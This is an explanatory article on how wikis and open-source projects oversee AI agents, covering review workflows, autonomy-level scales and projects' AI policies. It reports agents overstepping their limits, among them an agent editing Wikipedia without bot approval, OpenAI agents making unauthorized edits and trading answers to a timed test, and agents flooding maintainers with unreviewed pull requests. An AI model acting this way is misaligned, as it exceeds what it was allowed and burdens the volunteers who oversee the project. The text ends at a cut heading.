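# Autonomy and Human Oversight of AI Agents in Shared, Human-Run Projects

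## How shared projects are run and how AI agents enter them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Since 2025, agents have become increasingly common in shared projects, such as wikis and code bases, which many people build together under rules they set themselves. Much of the software behind the internet comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and propose to change. Volunteers do much of the work on these projects and on wikis such as Wikipedia, and they wrote their rules with human contributors in mind. They now have to decide how much an agent may do before a person gets involved, which of its actions someone should approve beforehand, and how to limit the damage when an agent goes wrong.

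How AI agents enter a shared project depends largely on how ordinary changes get into it. A wiki edit goes live before it is checked, while a change to a code project is checked first.

### A change to a wiki

Suppose a reader of Wikipedia notices that an article gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. She presses "edit", corrects the year, adds a short note explaining the change, and saves. Everyone who opens the article from then on sees her version. The software also adds her edit to a public list of recent changes. Volunteers watch this list to find mistakes and revert vandalism, according to Wikipedia's help page on recent changes (May 2024 copy). Reverting a change means restoring the earlier version, which takes seconds once somebody has spotted the problem, because the wiki keeps all earlier versions.

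Wiki editors call this checking "patrol". Sugar Labs' *Wiki Team/Guide/Patrolled Edits*, a guide from an open-source education project, explains a simple form of it. A red exclamation mark appears beside each unreviewed edit. A user with the patrol permission compares the old and new versions, then clears the mark if nothing is clearly unacceptable. The guide presents this minimal check as a way to keep vandalism down that leaves the real editing still to do. Wikipedia gives patrollers more options. Its page on recent changes patrol, again in a copy from May 2024, offers ready-made messages that ask for a source or threaten a block, and explains when to revert an edit and when to nominate a page for deletion.

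If a patroller reverts the reader's change to the year and she still thinks she is right, she can make her case on the article's discussion page. Other editors join in and look for a version they can agree on. When people keep reverting each other, an administrator can lock the page for a while, and the editors can invite the wider community to weigh the arguments.

According to Wikipedia's page on reviewing pending changes, certain edits to a few pages are not published until a reviewer has checked them for vandalism, copyright problems and breaches of the rules on living people. On all other pages, a bad edit stays in public view until someone notices it.

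### A change to a code project

Work on a code project usually starts from an issue, which is a public report of a fault or a request for a feature. Say a user reports that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. A contributor copies the code, writes a fix and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect only when a maintainer merges it into the project's own copy. Maintainers are people the project trusts to review, accept and release changes. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) explains that outside contributors typically have no direct write access.

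Automated tests run on the proposed fix, and then a maintainer reads it. The code must be correct and fit the project's conventions and design. A post by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) lists what the maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on cloud systems, have to do with every pull request: read and understand it, judge its correctness and its effect on security, and consider whether they can maintain it for years. Usually they also have questions, and more than one person reviews the change before it is merged. The contributor answers the questions and revises the fix, and a maintainer eventually merges it or closes the request. A merged fix reaches users with the next release.

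A bad pull request therefore doesn't harm users while it sits in the queue, but it starts taking up a maintainer's time when the maintainer opens it. A bad wiki edit can mislead readers immediately and takes up volunteers' time later.

### What the volunteers rely on

Both workflows rely on volunteers' time, and projects also use review to train newcomers. Colas (2025) is on the core team of Wagtail, a system for managing websites. In *Open source maintenance, new contributors, and AI agents*, he writes that his team wants to spend its limited reviewing hours on people who will learn from the feedback, and would rather not see its comments pasted into a chatbot.

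How closely reviewers look at a change depends on the contributor's reputation. Contributors build that reputation over months, through earlier changes and their responses to criticism, and studies cited by Raskin and colleagues link it to whether maintainers accept a pull request. Many contributors have no such record, however. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which casual contributors made up 48.98% of contributors to popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and supplied 1.73% of the recorded changes. When reviewers don't know a contributor, they have to go by what they can see in the current exchange.

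Shared projects also make their rules through discussion. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a March 2026 article about an AI agent of that name, describes a thread in which Wikipedia's editors had been debating their defences against agents since mid-February. The thread had drawn over 140 comments from more than 36 people. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* recounts that later in March the editors adopted a stricter guideline on AI-generated text, proposed by one of them, Ilyas Lebleu. Deciding this way is slow, and it assumes that participants will give reasons and can change their minds.

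It also assumes that someone can answer questions about the work. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool for packaging web code, allows contributors any tools they like but holds them fully accountable for the result and expects them to be able to answer questions about it during review. A maintainer who asks why a line is there wants to know what the contributor was trying to do and whether that person will still be around if the line breaks something.

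### Agents, bots, operators and harnesses

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. The definition at the start of this section draws on both and does not specify how much a person supervises the agent.

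The model only produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and determines which actions it can technically take. It passes the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a page or save an edit. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or something stops it. An instruction in the goal, such as "do not post in public", influences which actions the model requests, while removing the posting tool prevents the harness from carrying out a request to use it.

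Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, has based a rule on this difference. According to its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), people on the network must assume that a language model may take any action its harness allows, whether or not the action makes sense, and even if the model has behaved well so far.

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it accounts and credentials (the passwords and access keys that let it act). A bot is any program that acts through an account with little or no human involvement. An agent that edits a wiki unsupervised is therefore a bot, but it is very different from older bots, which follow fixed rules.

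A bot that renames a category on Wikipedia makes the same substitution on every page its operator has listed. Other editors can read the rule and know what the bot will do. Wikipedia's bot policy, in a copy from May 2024, relies on this predictability. Operators need approval for each task, and an unsupervised bot should not normally make changes that depend on context. Those changes include spelling corrections, because an operator can rarely foresee every case in which a rule would misfire. TomWikiAssist, by its own account as reported by Gizmodo, was instructed to edit Wikipedia and chose the articles itself, so nobody could have approved a list of its edits beforehand.

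The policy also requires the operator's own account to be easy to find on the bot's user page, so that people can reach a human. The operator must repair any damage the bot causes and should not use the bot's account to answer messages about it. With an AI agent, it is much harder to tell whether a person has read such a message, because a language model can answer every one fluently.

### How agents arrive

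Outside operators send many of the agents that enter shared projects. In August 2025, Wagtail's team began to see at least two or three pull requests a week that seemed to come from agents with little or no human oversight. Colas estimates that they make up one in every two or three pull requests from new contributors. His team's experienced reviewers based this estimate on style, such as overlong descriptions and changes far larger than the task. On Libera.Chat, people keep connecting agents that run on two software packages, OpenClaw and Hermes, although the network's policies together forbid it. The network requires anyone who runs such a program in someone else's channel to get permission from the people in charge there. Several of the agents' administrators have written to the network's staff, apparently believing that the policy does not cover their software.

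The operator has the most control over an agent of this kind and can narrow its task, withdraw its credentials or switch it off. A project can close the pull request or block the account, often without knowing who the operator is. It can also try to instruct the agent directly. Wagtail, for example, has added an instruction to a file that coding agents commonly read, telling them to disclose that AI wrote the code and that no human has reviewed it. Colas reports that this seems to work with many popular agents, though an operator can tell an agent to ignore it.

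Other agents are installed by the project itself. The owner of a code repository can switch on GitHub Copilot as a reviewer, which then comments on each pull request. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares repositories that did this with a control group. The AI reviewer reduced the maintainers' workload. Contributors sent more pull requests in the first few months, but their contributions then fell below the level of the control group. They also handed more of their pull requests to automated agents, and more pull requests failed. Because owners choose whether to adopt the tool, the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it gives some reason to think that installing an agent to review pull requests encourages people to use agents to submit them. The maintainers do at least control the reviewing agent, since they decide what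 it may do and can remove it.

Some agents enter a project while doing another task, without anyone intending them to. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports edits, nearly all of them tests in practice areas, that the foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes agents trading answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. The volunteers have no operator to write to, and the company may not know that its agents are there. Only the company can restrict the agents at the source, through the harness and network connection it gives them, so the site's own people have to detect the activity and undo it. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes Selena Deckelmann, the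 foundation's chief product and technology officer, asking AI companies to at least make their systems easy for website owners to identify.

### The imbalance of effort

An agent can produce a contribution in seconds or minutes, but a person needs much longer to judge it. Kyverno's maintainers once received 20 pull requests within 15 minutes. If each took 20 minutes to read and answer, a volunteer would need nearly seven hours to get through them. On the German wiki, one moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*.

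Even correct code can take a lot of work to review. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review, distinguish correctness from what they call reviewability, which is whether a pull request comes with enough context, evidence and human engagement for a reviewer to spend time on it productively. A correct change with no explanation can be harder to review than an unfinished one with a clear purpose, because the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and test it from scratch. A plausible patch was some evidence that the contributor understood the problem when writing one required that understanding, but it is much weaker evidence when an agent wrote it.

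The extra work per contribution looks modest on average, but a minority of submissions causes most of the trouble. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 pull requests by agents. Of these, 28.3% merged instantly. Most of those were narrow, routine changes, although an instant merge does not show that anyone read the code carefully. The agent or its operator abandoned others once reviewers gave feedback that called for judgement, which wasted the reviewers' time. A statistical model using simple clues such as file types and the size of the change could identify 69% of the high-effort requests before a person started reading, by flagging a fifth of the total.

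Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "slop", a slang word for low-value AI output. They found 1,786, with the monthly number rising from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. These counts depend on maintainers' judgements, which sometimes rested on little more than a hunch, and they include pull requests from people who pasted in a chatbot's code as well as from autonomous agents. Part of the rise may reflect more maintainers using the label. The counts also exclude projects that close such requests without labelling them.

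Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged requests, and two of them accounted for about 42% of the total. The requests came from 1,074 authors, at a median of one each, so blocking every author after a first flagged request would have kept out at most 712 of the 1,786, or about 40%. The median request changed 37 lines, and maintainers typically closed these requests within three days, mostly without giving a reason. Each request took fairly little effort to dismiss, but their number creates a burden that falls heavily on a few projects.

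This may also harm honest newcomers. A study of 294 repositories, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18.18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. The figure does not show how many of those contributors used AI or how many met reviewers who had become warier of strangers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points to repository studies in which many agent-generated pull requests received no human review.

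webpack has a name for unreviewed model output that someone sends to maintainers, "extractive contribution", because it extracts work from them in the form of review. The project's remedy is to require a human in the loop, here a contributor who reads and reviews everything the model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. That returns the first reading to the person who set the agent to work. It has no hold on an agent that strayed in, since nobody decided to submit anything.

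## Levels of autonomy for AI agents

webpack's rule that contributors must read everything a model wrote before submitting it limits the agent's autonomy level, which is how much an agent may decide and do before a person must take part. Engineers have graded machines in this way since the 1970s, and several groups have published scales for AI agents since 2025. These scales mostly describe an agent and the person it works for. They leave out the volunteers whose project the agent is changing.

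### Where the scales come from

The idea of levels of autonomy comes from research on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of these vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. At the first level of their ten-level scale, a person makes and carries out every decision. At the tenth, the computer acts entirely by itself and informs the person only if it decides to.

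A single scale of autonomy is a poor fit for a machine that does part of a job alone and leaves the rest to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. For example, a tool for wiki patrollers might collect all recent changes and rank them by how much they look like vandalism, but leave a person to choose which ones to revert and then revert them. It would get a high grade for the first two functions and a low one for the last two. The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because automating part of a job also changes what the person does.

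Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that such models, which are based on human information processing, may not describe how people behave when they run complex systems. An autonomy level therefore describes how someone has arranged the work, but is weaker evidence of how closely a person will supervise it.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, defined as whoever makes the initial request. In a shared project, the user is normally the agent's operator. The scale also uses "operator" in a narrower sense, for a user who directs the work step by step at the lowest level of autonomy.

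To make the levels comparable, the paper uses a hypothetical example in which the model, tools, computer and user request stay the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1, the user is an operator. She plans the work and does most of it, and the agent helps when she calls on it. It suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, summarises a report when she presses a key, and completes lines of code when she charts the data. It may propose a step unprompted, but it can't take that step until she approves. It leaves judgements to her, such as which sources are more reliable. The user keeps control throughout, so this level suits work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone must be accountable for the result.

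At level 2, the user and the agent collaborate. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide up the work. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis. They work in parallel and put their findings into a shared document. Control can pass in either direction at any time. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part. If the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to skip the article.

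The agent takes the lead from level 3 upwards. It plans and does most of the work over a long period, and consults the user for her knowledge and preferences. In this consultant role, she can pause the agent, comment on its document or ask it to redo a step, but she may be unable to edit the work or take it over. If she wants to see the research questions before data analysis starts, she has to ask and wait for a revised plan. Her influence depends heavily on whether the agent consults her at the right moments.

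The user at level 4 is an approver. The agent contacts her only if it gets stuck, needs something such as a password, or needs permission for a consequential action. She can specify in advance which actions need her approval. The agent shows her its plan but doesn't ask for comments. When choosing a format for the final report, for example, a level 3 agent may ask her what the report should achieve, while a level 4 agent picks a bulleted document and asks her to confirm. Control returns to her only for that answer, and the agent then continues.

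At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision and keeps trying until it has solved or avoided each obstacle. The user can read a log of its activity but can't intervene, except to shut it down with an emergency switch. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for using these agents in a closed environment, where their actions can't affect the outside world.

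The scale classifies agents by their design, which can differ from how people use them. An agent that asks for approval is at level 4 even if its operator clicks "approve" without reading anything. The user can also be another AI system, such as a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent. An agent that gets all its approvals from a second agent could therefore be at level 4 without a person checking anything.

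### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one work unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator could do sums in the background all day, with high autonomy but low agency. One that can browse the web and run code but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. People can therefore restrain an agent by limiting its tools or by making it ask before using them.

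Lassiter and Bent define autonomy differently, as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By their definition, a better model can make an agent more autonomous even if nobody changes what it is allowed to do. They also cite a study in which some users were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go. Choosing a sensible level of autonomy is therefore not enough if users don't know what their role involves.

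In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) turn the distinction between capability and permission into a procedure. They say that the five user roles are clear but come with no method for assessing an agent's abilities or weighing the consequences of a given level. They use two scales instead. The Autonomous Capability Level describes what an agent can do, from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, describes how much the organisation permits the agent to do.

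At A1, a person does the work and calls on the agent for small, bounded tasks. At A2, the agent gives advice and people carry out any action. At A3, the agent acts under supervision, which means either that a person approves its actions or that people can reverse them or limit the harm. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps, even though some may be irreversible. At A5, people set policies and the agent makes the decisions. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

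An assessor starts with the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it can have. A C4 agent, for example, can have at most A4. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the assessor considers a lower one. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

The company has applied this procedure to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents each rate C3, but together they can plan and complete a whole repair, so the system rates C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out analytical tasks at C3, but the company allows it only to advise, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The examples show that a company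 can use the procedure, but they provide little evidence that it prevents harm, since Zheng and colleagues give no error or accident rates for either system.

Separating capability from permission is useful when a better model comes out, because the agent's capability may rise immediately but its permission stays the same until someone decides to change it. The company can also move an agent from A2 to A3 as it gains confidence in the agent, or back again, without reassessing what the agent can do.

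The procedure is harder to apply to a shared project. Zheng and colleagues tie permission to accountability, so an organisation shouldn't give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. When ExxonMobil grants an agent permission, it also bears much of the harm from a mistake. In a shared project, an outside operator can let an agent work unsupervised and leave the volunteers to deal with the consequences.

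### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. A third party, such as a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, would issue the certificate. Other developers and agents could read it in the agent's metadata.

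To get an autonomy certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. A third party would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

The proposal includes a testing method called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a person or another AI system gives it approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice in the following one, and so on until it passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

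This method fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent that is bad at its job but never asks for permission would fail the first round and could end up with a lower autonomy level than a competent agent, although nothing in its design stops it from acting alone. Because a certificate is supposed to set an upper limit on an agent's autonomy, the testers would also have to check whether the agent stops and asks when it should, including when it could finish the task without help.

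A maintainer who receives a pull request from an unfamiliar agent might still find a certificate helpful. But many operators can change their agents' instructions and tools, which could invalidate the certificate. The certificate would also describe only how the agent works with its user, not whether anyone in the project has a say before the agent acts.

### Levels that depend on the task

In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) make an agent's level of autonomy depend on the task, its context and how the team works together. They look at four powers: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing how the team collaborates.

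The scale runs from AL0 to AL4. A passive tool (AL0) has none of the powers of the higher levels. A suggestive assistant (AL1) only offers suggestions, which someone must confirm before use. A delegated executor (AL2) carries out assigned tasks. A proactive actor (AL3) can also divide its work into smaller tasks and start them within its assigned scope, but it needs human approval for critical decisions. An autonomous orchestrator (AL4) can change the collaboration itself, including who takes part and which rules apply.

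TomWikiAssist can start its own tasks, unlike a bot that renames categories. The category bot fits AL2 because its operator has already decided what it should do, while TomWikiAssist chose its own articles and is closer to AL3.

Hasan and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an existing tool in which several agents help a person write and rank software requirements. While one agent writes the requirements, a developer agent and a quality-assurance agent only offer suggestions, so they work at AL1. When the group ranks the requirements, the same two agents each produce their own lists, which feed into the result, so they rise to AL2. The example shows how to apply the scale but doesn't test whether teams work better or more safely with it.

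In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving vehicles and focuses more on who decides when control changes hands. A level 3 surgical robot might stitch a wound by itself and call the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A level 4 warehouse robot works continuously by itself, but a supervisor can override it. Mirsky also argues that an agent should sometimes refuse an instruction, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk into traffic.

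An agent in a shared project could face a similar conflict if its operator told it to continue after the volunteers had asked it to stop. However, Mirsky's scale measures the agent's independence from its human teammate and does not account separately for those volunteers.

### Grading one agent against two parties

When an agent works on a shared project, its operator has asked for the work, but the community that has to deal with the result may not have. Either the operator or the community may supervise the agent closely while the other does not supervise it at all. For example, a wiki editor might read every sentence before her agent saves it, but other editors would not see the change until then. A programmer might let an agent open pull requests all night without reading them, leaving a maintainer to check them.

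In an invented example, an open-source mapping program has a code repository and a manual on a wiki. Marta, an outside contributor, runs an agent that updates the manual and fixes small bugs in the code. The table shows which of the five user roles Marta and the community each have for each of the agent's activities. Because the roles are assigned for single actions, "observer" here means only that the party doesn't have to take part before the action takes effect. Marta can still stop her agent, and the community can revert its edits or block its account.

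| Action | Marta's role | The community's role |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code, wiki pages and discussions | Observer (5): the agent chooses what to read | Observer (5): the pages are public |
| Drafting changes | Collaborator (2): she and the agent edit the same file | None: the draft is on her computer |
| Commenting on issues | Observer (5): the agent posts without asking her | Observer (5): comments appear immediately |
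| Editing the wiki | Approver (4): she confirms each edit | Observer (5): edits go live before anyone checks them |
| Merging code | Observer (5): the agent opens pull requests without asking her | Approver (4): a maintainer decides whether to merge |

Nobody checks the agent's comments before they appear. A confident but wrong answer could mislead a user, and a volunteer would have to notice and correct it. The wiki edits and the code each get one check, by different people. Marta may know whether an edit matches what she intended, while a maintainer can better judge whether a change fits the project.

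A single number for the agent would hide these differences. Marta's five grades average 4.2, which rounds to level 4 and suggests that she approves the agent's important actions. She does approve the wiki edits, but she never sees the comments or pull requests before the agent submits them. Using the highest grade would put the agent at level 5, and a project that banned level 5 agents would stop it from reading public pages. The lowest grade, 2, describes only the drafts on her own computer.

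Averages can also hide a serious risk when organisations grade agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) combines the five user roles with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including what the agent can do, how many systems it can reach and whether people can undo its actions. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 would average about 1.17, well within the low-risk range. Liu and colleagues therefore put an agent in the highest of three risk tiers if it scores 3 on any feature.

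That rule keeps one serious danger from being averaged out, but it is too coarse for a public wiki. An agent scores 3 if its mistakes could affect the public, so a closely supervised spelling checker and an agent that writes whole articles alone could share a tier. Grading each action separately shows which actions lack supervision.

The grades can change without a different model or new instructions from Marta. If the wiki started holding edits to the installation page until a reviewer had checked them, the community would become an approver for that page and remain an observer for the others. If the maintainers gave the agent's account the right to merge code, the community would become an observer for code changes too.

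The community can verify its own role more easily than Marta's. Maintainers can check the repository's settings to confirm that the agent can't merge code without them. They can't easily tell whether Marta reads each wiki edit before confirming it or has passed that job to another agent. Her review can still save volunteers time by catching mistakes early, but they have to trust her to do it. A maintainer's review doesn't depend on that trust, though it uses volunteers' time instead of hers.

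## How much autonomy projects allow, and the arguments

A project can't see how carefully Marta reads her agent's work, but it can make reading it a condition of taking part. Most popular software projects with written rules about AI ask for some human involvement. A smaller group discourages or forbids AI-made code, and a few projects welcome it with hardly any conditions. Wikipedia's editors have written their newest rules about the text itself, and these apply whether a person or a program saves it.

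### What popular software projects have written down

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules on AI in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. They chose those with the most stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, excluding copies of other repositories and any with fewer than 100 recorded changes or none in 2026. They searched the projects' instructions for contributors and checked for separate policy files with names such as AI_POLICY.md. Of the 752 repositories with contributor instructions, 158 used terms such as "LLM" or "AI agents". Hora and Robbes read all 158 and discarded 45 that used the words for another purpose, for example because the project itself was about AI. Including the separate policy files brought the total to 118 repositories with rules for contributors.

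| What the policy does | Number of policies | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI help | 60 | 51% |
| Permits AI help without encouraging it | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids AI help | 26 | 22% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI help | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a human in the loop | 88 | 74% |

Every policy welcomes, permits or discourages AI help, and 78% allow it. Policies of all three kinds may also require disclosure or a human in the loop.

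These percentages describe the 118 projects with a policy. The search found no rules on AI in the other 882 repositories, so fewer than 9% of the 1,000 are known to require a human in the loop. Some of the 882 may keep their rules where the search didn't look. The projects with policies are also unusually large, with a median of 40,000 stars and 373 contributors, and a project with one maintainer may handle AI differently.

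The categories are broad, too. Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, requires contributors to read, review and understand everything an AI wrote before they request a review. Keras, a machine-learning library, is in the same category because of a sentence that places ultimate responsibility for code on its human author, which someone could accept even if nobody had read the code. Hora and Robbes also count Electron, a framework for desktop programs, among the projects that require disclosure, although the rule they quote only encourages it.

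A written rule also does not show that contributors follow it. Hora and Robbes leave open whether pull requests include the disclosures that projects ask for, and did not test whether anyone reads the code first.

### How strict the rules are

The strictest projects accept no AI-made contributions. The file server copyparty tells contributors not to use AI when writing code. PostgREST, which turns a database into a web service, forbids any content created with AI assistance, which would include documentation tidied up with a chatbot. Such rules don't need to mention agents, since they exclude all AI-made code. Other projects in the discouraging group are milder. The video app NewPipe generally prohibits generative AI for new features and larger changes, while the social network Mastodon "generally" does not encourage AI help.

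A more common approach is to allow AI help as long as a person takes responsibility for it. The Python package manager uv doesn't allow autonomous agents and requires that a person understand what the AI produced. Its developers say this is because their projects are foundational. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose which AI tool they used and how much of the work it did. They must also be able to explain, without help from an AI, what their changes do and how these interact with the rest of the system. In issues and discussions, a person must review and edit any AI-written text, partly to cut it to a readable length.

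Rules like these don't restrict most of an agent's autonomy. A contributor could let an agent plan, write and test a change unattended overnight on her own computer and still comply with uv's rule if she studied the result before submitting it. Ghostty's test is harder to pass by just clicking "approve", because a maintainer can ask her about the code.

Scientific Python, a community that supports research software, offers maintainers three model policies. One accepts AI-assisted contributions on the same terms as others, another accepts them only if a maintainer has agreed to the change beforehand, and the most restrictive rejects unsolicited AI-generated pull requests. All three exclude fully autonomous agents. The accompanying guide distinguishes between a developer who directs a capable model and reads its output, and cheap models that mass-produce pull requests unattended. Libera.Chat,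 a chat network, took a similar position at its July 2026 meeting, reaffirming that agent software able to "wander" should be banned.

Some projects are far more welcoming. OpenClaw, the agent software that people keep connecting to Libera.Chat, describes AI pull requests as "first-class citizens" and asks only for openness about AI use, so that reviewers know what to look for. Even so, Hora and Robbes cite OpenClaw in their list of measures against low-quality submissions, which includes a limit on pull requests per contributor. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, asks agents and anyone using them to mark the title of the pull request for "expedited processing", which could mean a quick merge or a quick closure.

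A project can also allow only the automation it has approved for a particular task. Wikipedia approves bots this way. In software, the clearest example is an exception LLVM has made to its general rule.

### LLVM's policy and the debate over it

LLVM is a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Its policy lets contributors use whatever tools they like, but they must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking another project member to look at it. The rule covers design proposals, security reports and comments on pull requests as well as code. Contributors should label work that contains substantial tool-generated content. The policy also strongly recommends that they write pull request descriptions themselves, including any open questions.

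The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and names GitHub's @claude agent as an example. It also bans tools that post their own comments on other people's code, unless a person reviews those comments first.

LLVM justifies the policy with a "golden rule" that reviewing a contribution should cost the project less than it gains. The policy also quotes Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, which calls a contribution "extractive" when reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the project gains from it. By that definition, an excellent patch that its sender never read might not be extractive. But a maintainer would have to review the patch to find that out, which uses up the time the rule is meant to save. Requiring the sender to read the patch first is a rough substitute for knowing its value in advance.

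If a maintainer thinks a pull request breaks the policy, they can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify why it should be reviewed. They can also label the pull request "extractive" to warn other reviewers. If the contributor doesn't improve the pull request, moderators can lock the conversation. The policy leaves these decisions to maintainers because nobody can weigh the drawbacks and benefits objectively.

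LLVM has made one exception to its ban on unattended agents, for the Bazel-fixer bot. It combines a conventional checking tool with language models to maintain the files that a program called Bazel uses to build the software. LLVM's project council approved a public proposal for the bot. An earlier copy of the policy has no section on exceptions, so LLVM seems to have banned unattended agents in general before allowing this one for a defined job. LLVM will consider further exceptions individually.

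LLVM adopted the policy after a public request for comments (RFC). Announcing the decision for the council, Alex, in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, said that the policy had broad support and that enough effort had gone into addressing opposing views. One objection was that the policy was too permissive. A participant in the *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* thread pointed out that LLVM had long discouraged automated and bulk changes, even those made with a simple find-and-replace script, and had allowed them only with prior approval. The participant wanted the same treatment for AI-generated changes, and argued that welcoming contributors doesn't override the project's duty of care to its users.

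This objection is strongest when an agent changes many files at once. If LLVM wanted to approve even a find-and-replace script in advance, when anyone could predict what it would do, there is more reason to require advance approval for a language model. The objection is less convincing for a single small fix that a contributor has directed, read and tested. Asking for prior approval for such a fix would add a second decision to the review that every pull request already gets.

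### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

English Wikipedia's first guideline, quoted in Willison (2025) as it stood on 24 November 2025, said that editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch. It didn't cover AI-written paragraphs added to existing articles. Editors accepted a broader version on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that administrative reports increasingly concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2, which fits Reporters' Lab's description of overwhelming support among more than 40 editors.

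Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, because the resulting text often violates the site's core content policies. There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance, if they know the source language well enough.

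Editors soon tightened the exception for their own writing. The early wording allowed "refinements", which could include reorganising a paragraph. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published a week after the vote, quotes a version that allows only "basic copyedits". Both versions include a warning that a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that its cited source no longer supports it. The rule is formally a guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows exceptions, though the press called it a ban.

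Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules, so an editor who works in several languages has to check the rules of each edition. In February 2026, German Wikipedia voted by a majority of almost two-thirds to ban articles generated with language models, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. It still allows AI for machine translation, finding errors and research. Spanish Wikipedia also has a ban.

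Rules about AI-written text are separate from rules about autonomous action. A person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks English Wikipedia's guideline even though no agent took part. An unattended agent that only corrects an article's categories generates no article text, but it still needs approval as a bot. TomWikiAssist wrote articles by itself, so both kinds of rule were relevant, and Wikipedia blocked it for running without bot approval. The distinction also matters for enforcement, because evidence that a model wrote a paragraph doesn't establish whether a person read it before saving.

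### Someone has to answer for the work

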